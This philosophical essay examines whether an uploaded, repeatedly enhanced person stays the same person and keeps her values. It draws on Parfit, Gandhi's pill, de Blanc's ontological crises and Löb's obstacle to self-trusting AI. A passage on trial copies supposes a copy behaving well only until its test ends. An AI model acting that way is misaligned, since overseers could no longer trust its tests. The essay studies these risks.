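Some philosophers hold that a person is a living animal, and others that she is her brain. On either view, the upload isn't the teacher, even before the first doubling, however well it remembers her life. The amount of growth doesn't matter either, since she would survive if surgeons could enlarge her living brain a millionfold. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a product called Merge, which moves a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They point out that anyone who thinks people are their brains should regard it as unsafe.

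The inventor Ray Kurzweil objects that bodies don't keep the same matter anyway. He says even neurons replace all their molecules within a month, so a person is more like the pattern water makes as it runs past rocks in a stream than like a lump of matter. A defender of the bodily view can accept that the molecules change and still deny that the pattern could survive without the brain, since the brain stays alive while it replaces them.

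An upload has a better chance of counting as the same person under psychological theories, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit did most to develop. Parfit (1973) defines psychological connectedness as the direct links between a person at two times, such as the link between an experience and her memory of it, or between an intention and the later act. Psychological continuity is a chain of such links. If the teacher can't remember anything of her sixth birthday, she has no direct link of memory to it. But if at twenty she remembered being twelve, and at twelve she remembered being six, a chain still connects her to her six-year-old self.

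Thomas Reid showed in 1785 why the difference matters. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy flag as a young officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but not the flogging. If being the same person meant remembering the earlier person's experiences, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. This is a contradiction, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. A theory based on chains of memory avoids it, since the general remembers the officer's experiences and the officer remembered the boy's.

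The teacher's upload passes the chain test easily, because after each doubling it remembers the previous stage. But technicians could also load her mind onto two machines at once. The copies can't both be her, since they are not each other, and neither has a better claim to be her. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, explains that Parfit's theory therefore counts a future person as her only if the chain doesn't branch, so she survives if the technicians make one copy but not if they make two.

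Parfit thought it would be absurd to dread the second copy. If one copy is as good as ordinary survival, he asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" He concluded that identity is not what matters. In his view, she has reason to care whether someone in the future will have memories of her experiences, intentions to carry out her plans, and other such links to her, and she should care less as those links get weaker.

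### Schneider on the pattern

Many people who hope to be uploaded believe that a person is a pattern that could run on a brain or a computer. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls this view patternism, and one of her two objections to it concerns copying. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), she retells Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, whose hero, Jake Sullivan, has a brain tumour that doctors can't remove. He pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He lies in the scanner expecting to wake up cured, but then hears a doctor telling him to come out. He still has the tumour, and the android will live the healthy life he had paid for.

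Schneider thinks the man who gets out of the scanner is obviously Jake, so the android is not. *Future Minds* (Schneider, 2008) also argues that if the copy isn't you when the original survives, it isn't you when the scanner destroys the original, because whether you exist can't depend on what happens to someone else. Parfit's rule against branching implies that survival can depend on whether there is a second copy. He accepts this, and takes it as a sign that survival in the strict sense was never very important. Someone who finds that incredible has a good reason to side with Schneider and stay out of the scanner.

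Schneider's other objection applies even if nobody makes a copy. Patternists say that an upload is you because it has your pattern, which includes your senses, reasoning circuits, attention and memories. But the purpose of enhancement is to change that pattern. Schneider thinks it is clear that you would survive having tiny robots repair your ageing cells, and that you would not survive a procedure that wiped out your childhood memories. She is unsure about cases in between, such as a memory chip for law school, a bat's sense of echolocation, or the removal of a bad relationship from memory. The route to superintelligence may consist largely of such cases, and she says it may be "the technophile's alluring path to suicide" if there is no rule for deciding them.

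This is a serious problem for anyone who says, without qualification, that the same pattern means the same person. But nobody's pattern stays the same for long, and learning to read must alter a child's considerably. Schneider suggests that patternists could count an enhancement as safe if it changed the brain in much the way the brain naturally changes itself. That would probably allow a good deal of extra learning, but it is much less clear that it would allow 20 doublings.

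### Five per cent at a time

In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines someone who adds a chip for working memory, then years later another that connects her to the internet, and keeps going. Schneider asks at what point you would stop being you. Suppose that each time the teacher doubles her capacity, she keeps 95% of her remaining direct links to her original self.

| Doublings | Capacity compared with the original | Original links remaining |
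|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 95% |
| 5 | 32 times | 77% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 60% |
| 14 | 16,384 times | 49% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 times | 36% |

Parfit called two stages of a life strongly connected if they share at least half as many links as hold from one day to the next in nearly everyone's life. If the teacher started with about the full day-to-day number, each stage would be strongly connected to the next, but after 14 doublings she would no longer be strongly connected to the woman she was at the start. She would survive by the test of continuity, but her connectedness to that woman would keep weakening, a little at each step.

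The 95% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If she kept 99% each time, 82% would remain after 20 doublings. It would also matter which links she lost, because she could probably spare her old telephone numbers but not her memory of her father's voice.

She might lose nothing, since an upload could store every memory she ever had, and Bostrom's conditions (a) and (e) require something close to that. Her human memories would then be complete, but they might make up only a millionth of the contents of her mind. By Parfit's count she would be as connected to her earlier self as ever, because he counts the links and not the share of the mind they occupy.

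A small share may be less worrying than it sounds. A millionth of a mind a million times larger is as big as her whole mind is now. She could devote that much to her children day and night and use the rest for physics. They would get more of her attention than they do now, when she also has marking to do. But the part that loved them would be only a millionth of the whole mind, and it might have little influence on what the whole mind did. Whether she still had her old values is a separate problem from whether they could keep control as the rest grew.

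### Memories that stop mattering

Agar's argument about identity mostly concerns this kind of dilution. He claims that radical enhancement could end a person's identity, not that it certainly would, and that it would be wise to avoid the risk. Danaher set out Agar's argument in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

Agar starts from autobiographical memory, a person's record of the events of her own life, which he thinks is essential to who she is. The brain stores only an outline of an event and fills it in each time she remembers it, using general knowledge and a sense of what matters. People said that Ronald Reagan, who had Alzheimer's disease, eventually forgot that he had been president. Agar suspects that the outlines were still there, but that Reagan had lost much of the background knowledge he needed to fill them in.

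Agar fears that enhancement could also interrupt remembering because the enhanced person would find her old life too trivial to reconstruct, even though she had all the knowledge she needed. Danaher's example is a 120-kilometre bicycle ride that felt like a real achievement on the day he did it. An enhanced Danaher might care about it no more than he now cares about a walk to the shops. Agar's own example is Anaplian, a character in a Culture novel by Banks, who comes from a world with roughly sixteenth-century technology. The Culture gives her great strength, senses for radio waves and control over pain, and she cares less and less about who she used to be.

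Danaher notes that Anaplian had good reasons to feel that way, since her people were backward and patriarchal. She might have stayed attached to a happier past. Being unable to remember something is also different from not bothering to. Most adults rarely think about the games they played at seven, but they can usually recall some of them if a brother brings them up. The upload could recall the bicycle ride in perfect detail. If that isn't enough for identity, then identity must also require caring about the past, and many ordinary people who dislike thinking about their youth would not meet that requirement.

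Danaher compares Agar's position to a game between a person and her future self. Suppose someone is deciding whether to take up smoking. She values her long-term health now, so she gives 1 point to never starting and −1 to starting. Once addicted, she will reverse the scores, giving 1 point to smoking and −1 to going without. She can't rely on her later self to protect her health, so she should treat that self as an opponent and never start. Agar thinks an unenhanced person likewise can't rely on her enhanced self to protect what she values now.

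The comparison with the smoker is fair as a warning, but most people think she is right before she becomes addicted and wrong afterwards, whereas an enhanced self might care less about cycling because she had discovered something better. Agar would answer that this doesn't matter. In his letter, he says there is nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman, or about being a chimpanzee, but his own values make it wrong for him to become either. That answer applies whether or not the posthuman would still be Agar, which suggests that he worries more about losing what he loves than about ceasing to exist.

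### Methuselah

Someone who refuses to grow can also lose touch with her earlier self if a superintelligence keeps her alive long enough. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis considered Methuselah, who lived 969 years according to the Bible. New memories crowd out his old ones, so that at 150 he remembers hardly anything from before he was 20, and at 969 hardly anything from before he was 839. His opinions, character and ambitions fade in the same way.

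On Parfit's theory, an unbroken chain makes Methuselah one person throughout his life. According to its abstract, *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) describes Lewis's opposing view that direct links are necessary both for identity and for what matters, so a body that outlives them comes to belong to a different person. If the links lasted 137 years, to use Lewis's example, every 137-year span of Methuselah's life would be a person, and these people would overlap, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. Weir reports that Lewis admitted any such cutoff is more or less arbitrary.

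Even with perfect care, living with an ordinary brain could therefore damage identity as much as growth does. If a woman lost 1% of her remaining links to the present each year, fewer than half would be left after 69 years and about 13% after 200. She would still have the same body and garden, and perhaps the same husband, but by Lewis's standard she would eventually be someone else.

The bioethicist Walter Glannon made a similar argument against living for 200 years or more. Bostrom replies that people could easily have projects lasting centuries, that old people often remember their early adulthood well, and that better memory would solve most of the problem. The last reply is a reason for at least some growth, since the teacher's upload might remember her first classroom perfectly after 900 years, while her twin sister, who stayed human, might have forgotten that she ever had a twin.

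The sister's superintelligence could help by keeping a record. Turner and Schneider discuss lifelogs, such as a camera worn round the neck that takes pictures throughout the day. They think lifelogs could strengthen psychological continuity by bringing back memories the wearer would otherwise have lost. They are less sure that lifelogs would help if identity depends on a person's own story of her life, since the device may end up writing the story for her. The sister might enjoy hearing her superintelligence describe her wedding, but if the description prompted no memory of her own, she would know about that day only from what she was told, as anyone else could.

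### Can anyone have it both ways?

Weir thinks that people who hope to become posthuman rely on two incompatible views of identity. They want to become posthuman so that they themselves can enjoy it. He argues that this desire makes sense if identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact, which seems to require something like an indivisible soul. But they expect to survive uploading because they think identity is only a matter of memories, character and so on. If they are right about identity, Parfit's arguments suggest that their own survival matters much less than they supposed.

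The philosopher Ernest Sosa had resisted this conclusion. He gives the example of someone who loves cubes but doesn't care about six-sided solids with square faces. When she learns that these are the same thing, she should start to love the solids, and she has no reason to give up cubes. Similarly, Sosa thinks people who learn that identity consists of psychological continuity should start to value that continuity. Weir prefers to compare them to someone who values amethyst because he believes it magically prevents drunkenness. If he learns that it is only violet quartz, he can sensibly stop treasuring it.

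Amethyst suits people who want simply to be there. It fits less well with much of what people say they want from the future, such as seeing a daughter grow up or finishing a book. Memories and intentions are a large part of those things, and they are as real on Parfit's view as on any other. Weir says he would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles, but others may reasonably want more than that.

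He also concludes that anyone who cares about the links should prefer enhancements that keep them strong, which will tend to be modest ones. If the teacher's concern for her future should match the proportion of links that survive, then a year of life after 20 doublings counts for 36% of a year lived with all her links intact. It would have to be about 2.8 times as good to be worth as much to her now. Life as one of Bostrom's posthumans might easily be that good, but it would have to be even better after a few more doublings, or if she lost more links at each one.

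No experiment can settle which theory is right. Turner and Schneider point out that the upload will believe it is the teacher whichever is true, because it has her memories and behaves as she did. They recommend "metaphysical humility" and want regulators to make companies tell customers about the dispute over identity, just as drug companies must disclose medical risks.

Danaher thinks a small chance of surviving could be worth taking if the only alternative were death. Agar agrees that it can be right to throw yourself from a car that is speeding towards a cliff. But he would rather survive as a moderately enhanced human, and he says his argument from identity gives no reason to reject a much longer life. A woman whom a benevolent superintelligence already keeps in good health is not facing imminent death. She could wait 200 years to see whether philosophers make any progress on identity,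 and would lose only the posthuman pleasures she might have had and, if Lewis is right, some of her links to the present.

### Which changes people mind

Ordinary judgments about identity don't follow any of the philosophers' theories very closely. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols ran five experiments in which people judged how much altering different parts of the mind would change who someone was. Moral traits mattered most. Memory, especially of emotional and personal events, mattered a fair amount, but perception and basic thinking skills mattered about as little as physical features.

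If those judgments are a good guide, enormous growth in calculation, vision and general knowledge need not threaten identity much. The teacher's friends might still recognise her after 20 doublings if she were as fair and patient as before. But they might decide that she was no longer the same person after one small change that made her cruel. Counting every link equally, as in the 95% example, would then be misleading.

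In *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect*, Kevin Tobia (2015) found that the direction of a change also matters. He used a story like that of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who survived an iron rod through his head. In one version, a kind man becomes cruel after the accident, and in the other, a cruel man becomes kind. The two changes are the same size, but people were more inclined to think the original man was gone when he changed for the worse.

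That evidence suggests people would be fairly willing to regard someone as the same person after an enhancement that improved her. But they would have to be able to recognise the improvement. If the upload acted on reasons too complicated for her friends to follow, they might mistake greater wisdom for coldness and conclude that she was no longer the person they knew.

People also seem protective of their own characters. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies on whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve various abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. An advertising slogan that presented the drug as enabling the person's real self, instead of enhancing it, removed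 this difference by making people more interested in changing a fundamental trait.

People count a man who becomes kinder as the same man but hesitate to improve their own deepest traits, which is a little odd. Perhaps they judge identity by what they approve of, and already approve of themselves. The slogan's effect also suggests that a persuasive servant could talk many people into an enhancement by calling it self-discovery, regardless of how the enhancement would change them.

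None of this shows who would really survive. Someone who says that a cruel man is "not the same person" may be speaking as loosely as the robber on trial who said he had been a different person. *Enhancement and Identity* reports that philosophers can separate survival from a person's idea of herself, but that the two often blur together in people's psychology. The experiments are better evidence about what people would regret losing, which may be nearly as useful to someone deciding whether to grow.

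### A space heater with prospects

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom uses a parable to pose an extreme version of the question. A rich industrialist leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of ThermoRex, his electric space heater. A heater can hardly benefit from anything, so the foundation gives it a mind and then improves it.

The engineers seem to have made a new person inside the old heater. Before they arrived, ThermoRex had no wishes and no future to look forward to, so it is hard to believe that it was lucky to be enhanced. It might well still survive by the bodily test, provided the engineers keep enough of the original parts. It also meets several of Bostrom's conditions, since it loses no capacities, can still warm a room, and had no memories or friends to lose.

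The teacher is in a better position than the heater because she already wants things. She would like to finish her book, see her niece settled, and understand why the sky is dark at night. If the upload remembers these wishes as its own and acts on them, she gets much of what she hoped for, even if it also does many things she never thought of. But if it drops them all in the first week and takes up games no human could follow, she may have done no more for herself than the industrialist did for his heater.

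## Gandhi's pill: keeping one's values while an uploaded mind is scaled up

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would be content with that desire once he had it, but he refuses because he has to decide with his current desires, and he doesn't want anyone to die. A teacher whose uploaded mind is about to be scaled up can reason the same way. If she knows that an enhancement would make her stop caring about her niece, she will turn it down because she cares about her now.

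This should protect people quite well from value drift, meaning changes in what a mind cares about that its earlier self would not have approved. Scott Alexander showed how the protection can fail in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). In his version, Gandhi is offered $1 million to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives, and with 99% of his reluctance left, he would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody. Gandhi accepts, and then receives the same offer again.

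### A million dollars a pill

Alexander supposes that 95% might be the lowest level at which Gandhi could be sure of still acting as a pacifist, so the original Gandhi plans to take five pills and stop. But 95%-Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he minds violence slightly less and thinks 90% would be fine. Suppose every Gandhi is comfortable with a version of himself at most five points lower.

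| Pills taken | Money | Reluctance left | Who approved the last five pills | Would the original Gandhi approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 million | 95% | 100%-Gandhi | Yes |
| 10 | $10 million | 90% | 95%-Gandhi | No |
| 50 | $50 million | 50% | 55%-Gandhi | No |
| 100 | $100 million | 0% | 5%-Gandhi | No |

Every Gandhi in the table acts on his own values, yet the last one is a murderer. Each Gandhi can approve of the next without the first approving of the last. Signed consent forms would therefore show that the teacher agreed to each of her enhancements, but not that she would have agreed to the result.

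The table assumes that each pill removes one point of the original hundred. If each removed 1% of whatever reluctance was left, Gandhi would still have 37% after 100 pills, so his reluctance would fall more slowly but keep falling. A Gandhi who foresaw this and had no way to stop himself from taking more pills should refuse even the first. Alexander finds that odd, since the first pill alone would earn him a million dollars and barely reduce his reluctance.

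A first step can also lead to a second without changing anyone's values. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) lists "cost-lowering" slopes among the ways this happens in law and politics. After one doubling, an upload already has the equipment and the engineers, so the next doubling is cheaper.

The teacher's reward for each step would be more intelligence. Nobody is likely to pay her to become crueller, so any change in her values would be a side effect that neither she nor the engineers had planned. That puts her in a worse position than Gandhi, who knows what the pill does.

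### Parts that rely on one another

Yudkowsky has argued that making people much more intelligent would be hard because each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are. He gives the example of Williams syndrome, which results from a missing piece of chromosome 7. Children with the syndrome are extremely friendly and show little fear of strangers. Many speak early and fluently but never learn basic arithmetic.

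Terrence Deacon, who studies the evolution of the brain, attributes this to the balance between brain regions. The back of the cortex is smaller than usual in these children while the front is close to normal, so signals from the front, including some social emotions, have more influence than they should. Another possible explanation is that the children become good at talking because it is one of the few skills they can practise, though that wouldn't explain why strangers don't frighten them.

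If Deacon is right, changing the relative size of two brain regions can change what a person cares about as well as what she can do. If engineers enlarged the parts of the teacher's upload that plan but not the parts that produce pity, they might make her colder without changing anything they thought of as a value. Yudkowsky expects the risk to grow as changes accumulate, because they would take the brain further from the conditions in which its parts evolved. He also warns that some kinds of madness might take a long time to show.

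Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, suggest asking of any proposed enhancement why evolution hasn't already produced it. Sometimes the answer gives reason for hope. More neurons would have needed more energy, which was scarce for most of human history, and a baby's head still had to fit through its mother's pelvis. Neither limit applies to an upload, so adding neurons might improve it.

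Running the whole upload faster is probably the safest change, since it speeds up every part equally. Even that could cause trouble, because brains learn partly by linking events that happen close together, and at 1,000 times normal speed a one-second pause would feel like 17 minutes. The engineers could avoid this by giving her a virtual world that ran as fast as she did.

### Values that lose their objects

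A person can also lose hold of a value by learning that the thing she valued doesn't exist, or doesn't exist in the form she imagined. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) studies this problem in machines. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains and how those things behave. In his example, a machine that knows only classical physics is meant to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If engineers then give it quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the machine can no longer tell what its goal requires. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

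De Blanc tried a repair on a simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then learns that the corridor has five. He wrote a program to find the translation between the two models that best matched each one's predictions to the other's. If φ translates a new square into old ones, and U gives the value of the old squares, the value of a new square x is U(φ(x)). In the best of ten runs, the two new ends matched the old ends, and the new middle square translated into about half of each of the old middle squares. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

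Other goals translate less cleanly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of its four squares, the same translation would give full value to the fourth of the five squares and about half value to the middle one, although the original goal had no half values. The program also produced different translations in different runs. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would need too much computing power for large ontologies.

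He points out that people have ontological crises too. Many are mild, and someone who loves sunsets will still love them after learning that the Earth moves around the Sun. But suppose the teacher has always wanted her pupils to get the marks they deserve. After several doublings, she understands brains far better and no longer sees a sharp difference between a lazy child and one who can't concentrate. She could stop caring about what pupils deserve, or decide that she had really cared about encouraging effort or treating children alike. Each choice keeps part of the old value, and it is hard to say which her earlier self would have called faithful.

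An agent could avoid ontological crises by caring only about its own inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this for machines because their builders want them to change the world, not just their own inputs. A person who cared only about how her life felt would also avoid these crises, but she would have no objection to entering Nozick's tank.

### Company and temptation

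Friends help keep each other's values steady, often just by looking shocked. An upload who ran 1,000 times faster than her friends would live through about five and a half years while they were away for a weekend. If she formed a cruel opinion on Friday evening, she would have held it for years before any of them could object. She could keep company with copies of herself, but they would share most of her blind spots.

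She might also change her motives on purpose. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala imagines someone who has a bad day and edits her brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss used to repel her, but in her new mood it seems less bad, so she makes another small edit. Like Gandhi, she is gradually giving up her original values, but without being paid to do so.

Sotala also discusses Bostrom's scenario in which people hand over their thinking to outside programs. They begin with arithmetic, move on to language, and finally let a program scan their goals and run their personal lives, until there is no conscious experience left. A person who chose to be served by a superintelligence could hand over her thinking in the same steps as easily as an upload could, since she would only have to keep accepting help.

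Sotala fears that minds might lose friendship, humour and art once they no longer needed them to survive. He compares this to an experiment from 1967 in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman moved viral RNA from dish to dish, supplying everything it needed to copy itself. The strands that copied fastest outnumbered the rest, and after 74 generations the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. But this result depended on competition between huge numbers of copies, so it applies much more to a society of uploads that multiply freely than to one teacher who never copies herself.

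### Judging a mind by its aims

The teacher could try to prevent all this by examining each enhanced self before she becomes it, but she couldn't predict everything it would do. If she could predict a chess grandmaster's every move, she could play as well as he does. She can still predict that he will beat her, because she knows he is good at chess and wants to win. Her enhanced self would outmatch her in every subject, as the grandmaster does in chess, so she would have to judge it by its aims.

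Most of the theory on this comes from people who worry about AI systems that improve themselves. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call reasoning about a more intelligent successor "Vingean reflection", after Vernor Vinge. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents their paper on how a system could reason reliably about its own future versions. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant describe a related difficulty, which is that an agent's models have to fit inside the world they represent. Similarly, the teacher's model of her successor has to fit inside her own mind, which is smaller than the successor's.

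Staying human doesn't avoid the problem, because a superintelligent servant might improve itself too, and its owner would then depend on its values surviving the changes. Yudkowsky thinks engineers could build a tidy, modular AI that upgraded itself a billion times with guarantees of correctness, whereas an upload would inherit the tangled structure of a human brain. The upload's one advantage is that it starts with human values, so nobody has to work out how to put them in.

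### Löb's theorem

A very cautious teacher might want a proof that her successor would be safe. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only on proofs, and found that a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 is an obstacle to this. Let T be a consistent set of proof rules strong enough for basic arithmetic. Löb showed that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P. So T can't prove that everything it proves is true. If it could, it could prove "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 1 = 2.

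This blocks the most natural way of approving a successor:

1. The teacher allows an action only if she has proved in T that it is safe.
2. Her successor will follow the same rule, but will find proofs that she could not.
3. She can't tell which actions it will take, only that it will have a proof in T that each one is safe.
4. To conclude that those actions really will be safe, she must prove in T that whatever T proves safe is safe.
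5. By Löb's theorem, she can do this for a particular action only if T already proves that action safe.

She would therefore need a separate proof for each thing her successor might do, but she wanted a successor partly because she couldn't find those proofs. She could approve a successor that used weaker rules than her own, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. If she began with 20 extra assumptions, she could give one up at each doubling. But each successor would accept fewer proofs than the last despite being more intelligent, and after the twentieth doubling she would have none left to give up.

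People don't rely on formal proofs when they agree to surgery, so Löb's obstacle may seem to be a worry only for logicians. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford, with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities. The teacher could simply be 99.9% sure that her successor was safe.

That would be enough for a few large changes but not nearly enough for many small ones. If an upload made a billion changes to itself, each with a one-in-a-million chance of damaging its values, it should expect about 1,000 damaging changes. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a risk of no more than about one in 100 billion per change, and ordinary judgment is nowhere near that reliable. Formal proof might be reliable enough, at least for changes that the engineers had designed to be easy to check.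 Programmers already prove useful facts about particular programs this way, but the brain wasn't designed to be easy to check.

Demski and colleagues say an agent trusts a later agent if it wouldn't choose to modify that later agent, given the chance. By this definition, the original Gandhi doesn't trust 95%-Gandhi, because he would stop 95%-Gandhi from taking the sixth pill if he could. Demski and colleagues then look for conditions under which an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent has no motive to change them over time.

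Their first result concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan for life at once. If rewards depend only on how the agent behaves and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, since it could behave the same way without the modification. Demski and colleagues call this unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled everything in advance never has to trust a later self with a new decision.

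Their second result allows the agent to decide as it goes, but it assumes that the agent's choices at different times fit together. In their example of how this can fail, an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other self presses green, it does better to press red, and it can end up with $5 when it could have had $10. Demski and colleagues admit that ruling out such cases is "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", and that their theorems are far from giving practical advice. For now, a person who wanted to trust her enhanced self would have to rely on precautions.

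### Copies, trials and a way back

The simplest precaution is to save a copy of the upload before each step. Storage would presumably be cheap, and the copy would be a complete record of what the teacher cared about, including things she had never put into words. But someone would have to guard it, since a thief could run it and do whatever he liked to her. A stored copy also would not by itself stop her successor from going wrong.

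It would help more if the engineers applied the next doubling to a copy, ran it in isolation, and saw what sort of person it became. At 1,000 times normal speed, ten years of the copy's life would take less than four days, so they could wait for some of the slower kinds of madness to appear. They would need many copies leading different lives, because a design might turn a mind cruel only after certain experiences. If that happened to one mind in a hundred, a hundred trials would have only a 63% chance of including a cruel one, and a 95% chance would take about 300.

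If an upload is a person, so are its trial copies, and a safety test that creates 300 of them creates a large number of people. Shutting them down afterwards might be killing them, while keeping them would leave the teacher with 300 nearly identical copies. Those that went mad would suffer before anyone noticed. A more intelligent copy might also guess that it was on trial and behave well until the trial ended, particularly if it wanted to be the copy that continued.

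If something went wrong, the engineers could shut down the damaged upload and restart the saved copy. If the upload had been running for only an hour, this might be no worse than forgetting an afternoon. But after ten years of her own time, she would lose all the memories and friendships she had formed since the copy was made, and people who think that direct links to the past are what matter would see something close to a death. She might also refuse to be restored. A murderous Gandhi sees nothing wrong with himself and would never ask anyone to bring back the old one, so someone else must be able to do it without his consent. That person would have the kind of power over him that Pettit calls domination.

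Human reviewers would soon fail to understand her. Her own saved copy could do better at first, because nobody knows more about what she meant by her promises. But a reviewer only one step behind can have drifted too. If the tenth self reviews the eleventh, and the eleventh reviews the twelfth, each may approve the next, like the Gandhis. The original would have to take part in every review and compare each new self with herself rather than with the one before it.

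*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a strict version of this for AI agents. The base model never changes, and each change to the parts around it must pass a statistical test that uses up some of a fixed allowance for error. The drawback is that the tests can only select among things the base model could already do. For the teacher, an equivalent rule would mean keeping her mind as it was and giving it better tools, which is not very different from being served.

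Alexander's own remedy is for Gandhi to commit to a limit before he takes the first pill. He could swear an oath to stop at five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls the limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on the same option without talking because it stands out. Here, Gandhi's successive selves have to settle on the same limit.

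Alexander uses the same trick on himself when he plays the computer game *Civilization* late at night. At midnight he wants ten more minutes, at 12:10 he wants another ten, and so on until sunrise. Midnight makes a good fence because it is a round number. If he ignores midnight, he has no reason to expect that he will respect 12:10, so he can treat the choice as between stopping now and playing all night.

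The teacher would have to set limits on how her values could change when she knew least about what lay beyond those limits. If she made her feelings for her family permanent, she would keep her love for her niece but also her unfair grudge against her sister. A rule that she must never harm a human being might become unclear once most of her friends were uploads, because it might not specify whether uploads count as human. This is an ontological crisis. And since a far more intelligent self could probably persuade a friend to remove the limits, she might have to set limits that no friend could remove, even if she had made a terrible mistake in choosing them.

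### Learning or corruption?

A lock that stopped every change in her values would also stop her from becoming a better person. Most people are glad that their values have changed since they were fifteen, but that isn't good evidence that their values improved, because they are judging by the values they have now. Gandhi would also be glad that his values had changed after his hundredth pill.

In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) tells a story in which the slope looks like moral progress. A man who wants to be more altruistic extends equal concern to all sentient creatures, then to all living things, and eventually to things that aren't alive. He takes each step because he can't find a clear line between what he already cares about and what comes next. Armstrong aimed the story at Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and were more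 like the people they wished to be.

Yudkowsky commented that he would show the story to the AI as an example of what not to do. He then imagined the AI asking him which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. In another reader's continuation of the joke, the human says he isn't intelligent enough to answer and asks for a small upgrade. The AI then asks him for a general rule for telling which upgrades are safe.

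Readers disagreed about which step was wrong. One chose the first, because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anyone's values, and another chose the last, because the earlier steps at least had reasons behind them. A third compared the man's first self to an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to give black people rights because women might be next. He was right that women would be next, but that was not a good reason to refuse. Similarly, the first self may reject the final one only because he hasn't yet followed the arguments in between.

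The pill is different because it changes Gandhi's feelings about killing without giving him an argument or any new information. If he had instead come to accept some violence after reading about a tyrant whom only force could stop, he could have explained why to his earlier self. One of Armstrong's readers proposed testing for this difference by having the first and final selves argue. The change counts as learning if the final self convinces the first.

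Another reader asked whether being convinced by hypnosis would count. The final self might consider hypnosis an acceptable way to persuade a slower mind. Limiting the final self to short written statements would make manipulation harder, but it could also hinder honest persuasion, since a racist may need to live next door to someone of another race before he changes his mind. Many of the values people are proudest of came from experience, and an earlier self who hasn't had that experience may be unable to appreciate the reasons for them.

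Armstrong suggested looking at where people with different values end up. If an enormous number of moral starting points lead to only a few final positions, the process probably determines the result more than the starting values do. The engineers could check this by giving trial copies of kind, selfish and devout people the same enhancement. But if the copies all came to agree, the enhancement might have overwritten their values, or they might all have discovered the same moral truth.

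The teacher faces a harder case than Gandhi's, since an enhancement could change her feelings and also give her a reason for the change. After ten doublings, she might care no more about her niece than about any other child, and explain that she now understands how much the others suffer. Her earlier self might find the argument impressive and still not want to become someone who accepted it. To find out whether the new understanding made her care less about her niece or only came at the same time, the engineers could try giving a trial copy the understanding without changing its affections, if the two could be separated.

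One of Armstrong's readers noted that letting the original self veto any result he dislikes would be safe but would leave bigots unchanged forever. He proposed allowing two or three steps without a veto, too few for values to become horrifying, and letting people raise or lower the limit later. With three steps, a slave owner might come to doubt slavery, and his changed self could then ask for three more. But 95%-Gandhi could ask for five more pills in the same way, so a limit that can be raised may not stop values from drifting.

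## Paul's vampire: can one rationally decide to become superintelligent?

Vetoes and limits on how far the teacher's values may change matter only once she has decided to let them change. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that the usual way of making such a decision doesn't work. Her main example is an invitation to become a vampire.

Oxford University Press' *Vampires and life decisions* describes one version of the choice, in which you have a single chance to accept a painless bite that will change you permanently. You would gain immortal strength and speed and intense new senses, but you would have to avoid sunlight, sleep in a coffin and drink the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends, whose interests and views used to be much like yours, have all accepted. They love being vampires and would never go back, but they can't explain why to a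 human.

Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, explains that a vampire's bite would change you in two ways. You would learn what being a vampire is like, which you could not learn any other way, just as someone who had never seen colour could not learn what light blue looks like from a description of the sky. The bite would also change what you care about most. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both, and she thinks having a first child, emigrating and joining the army can all be transformative.

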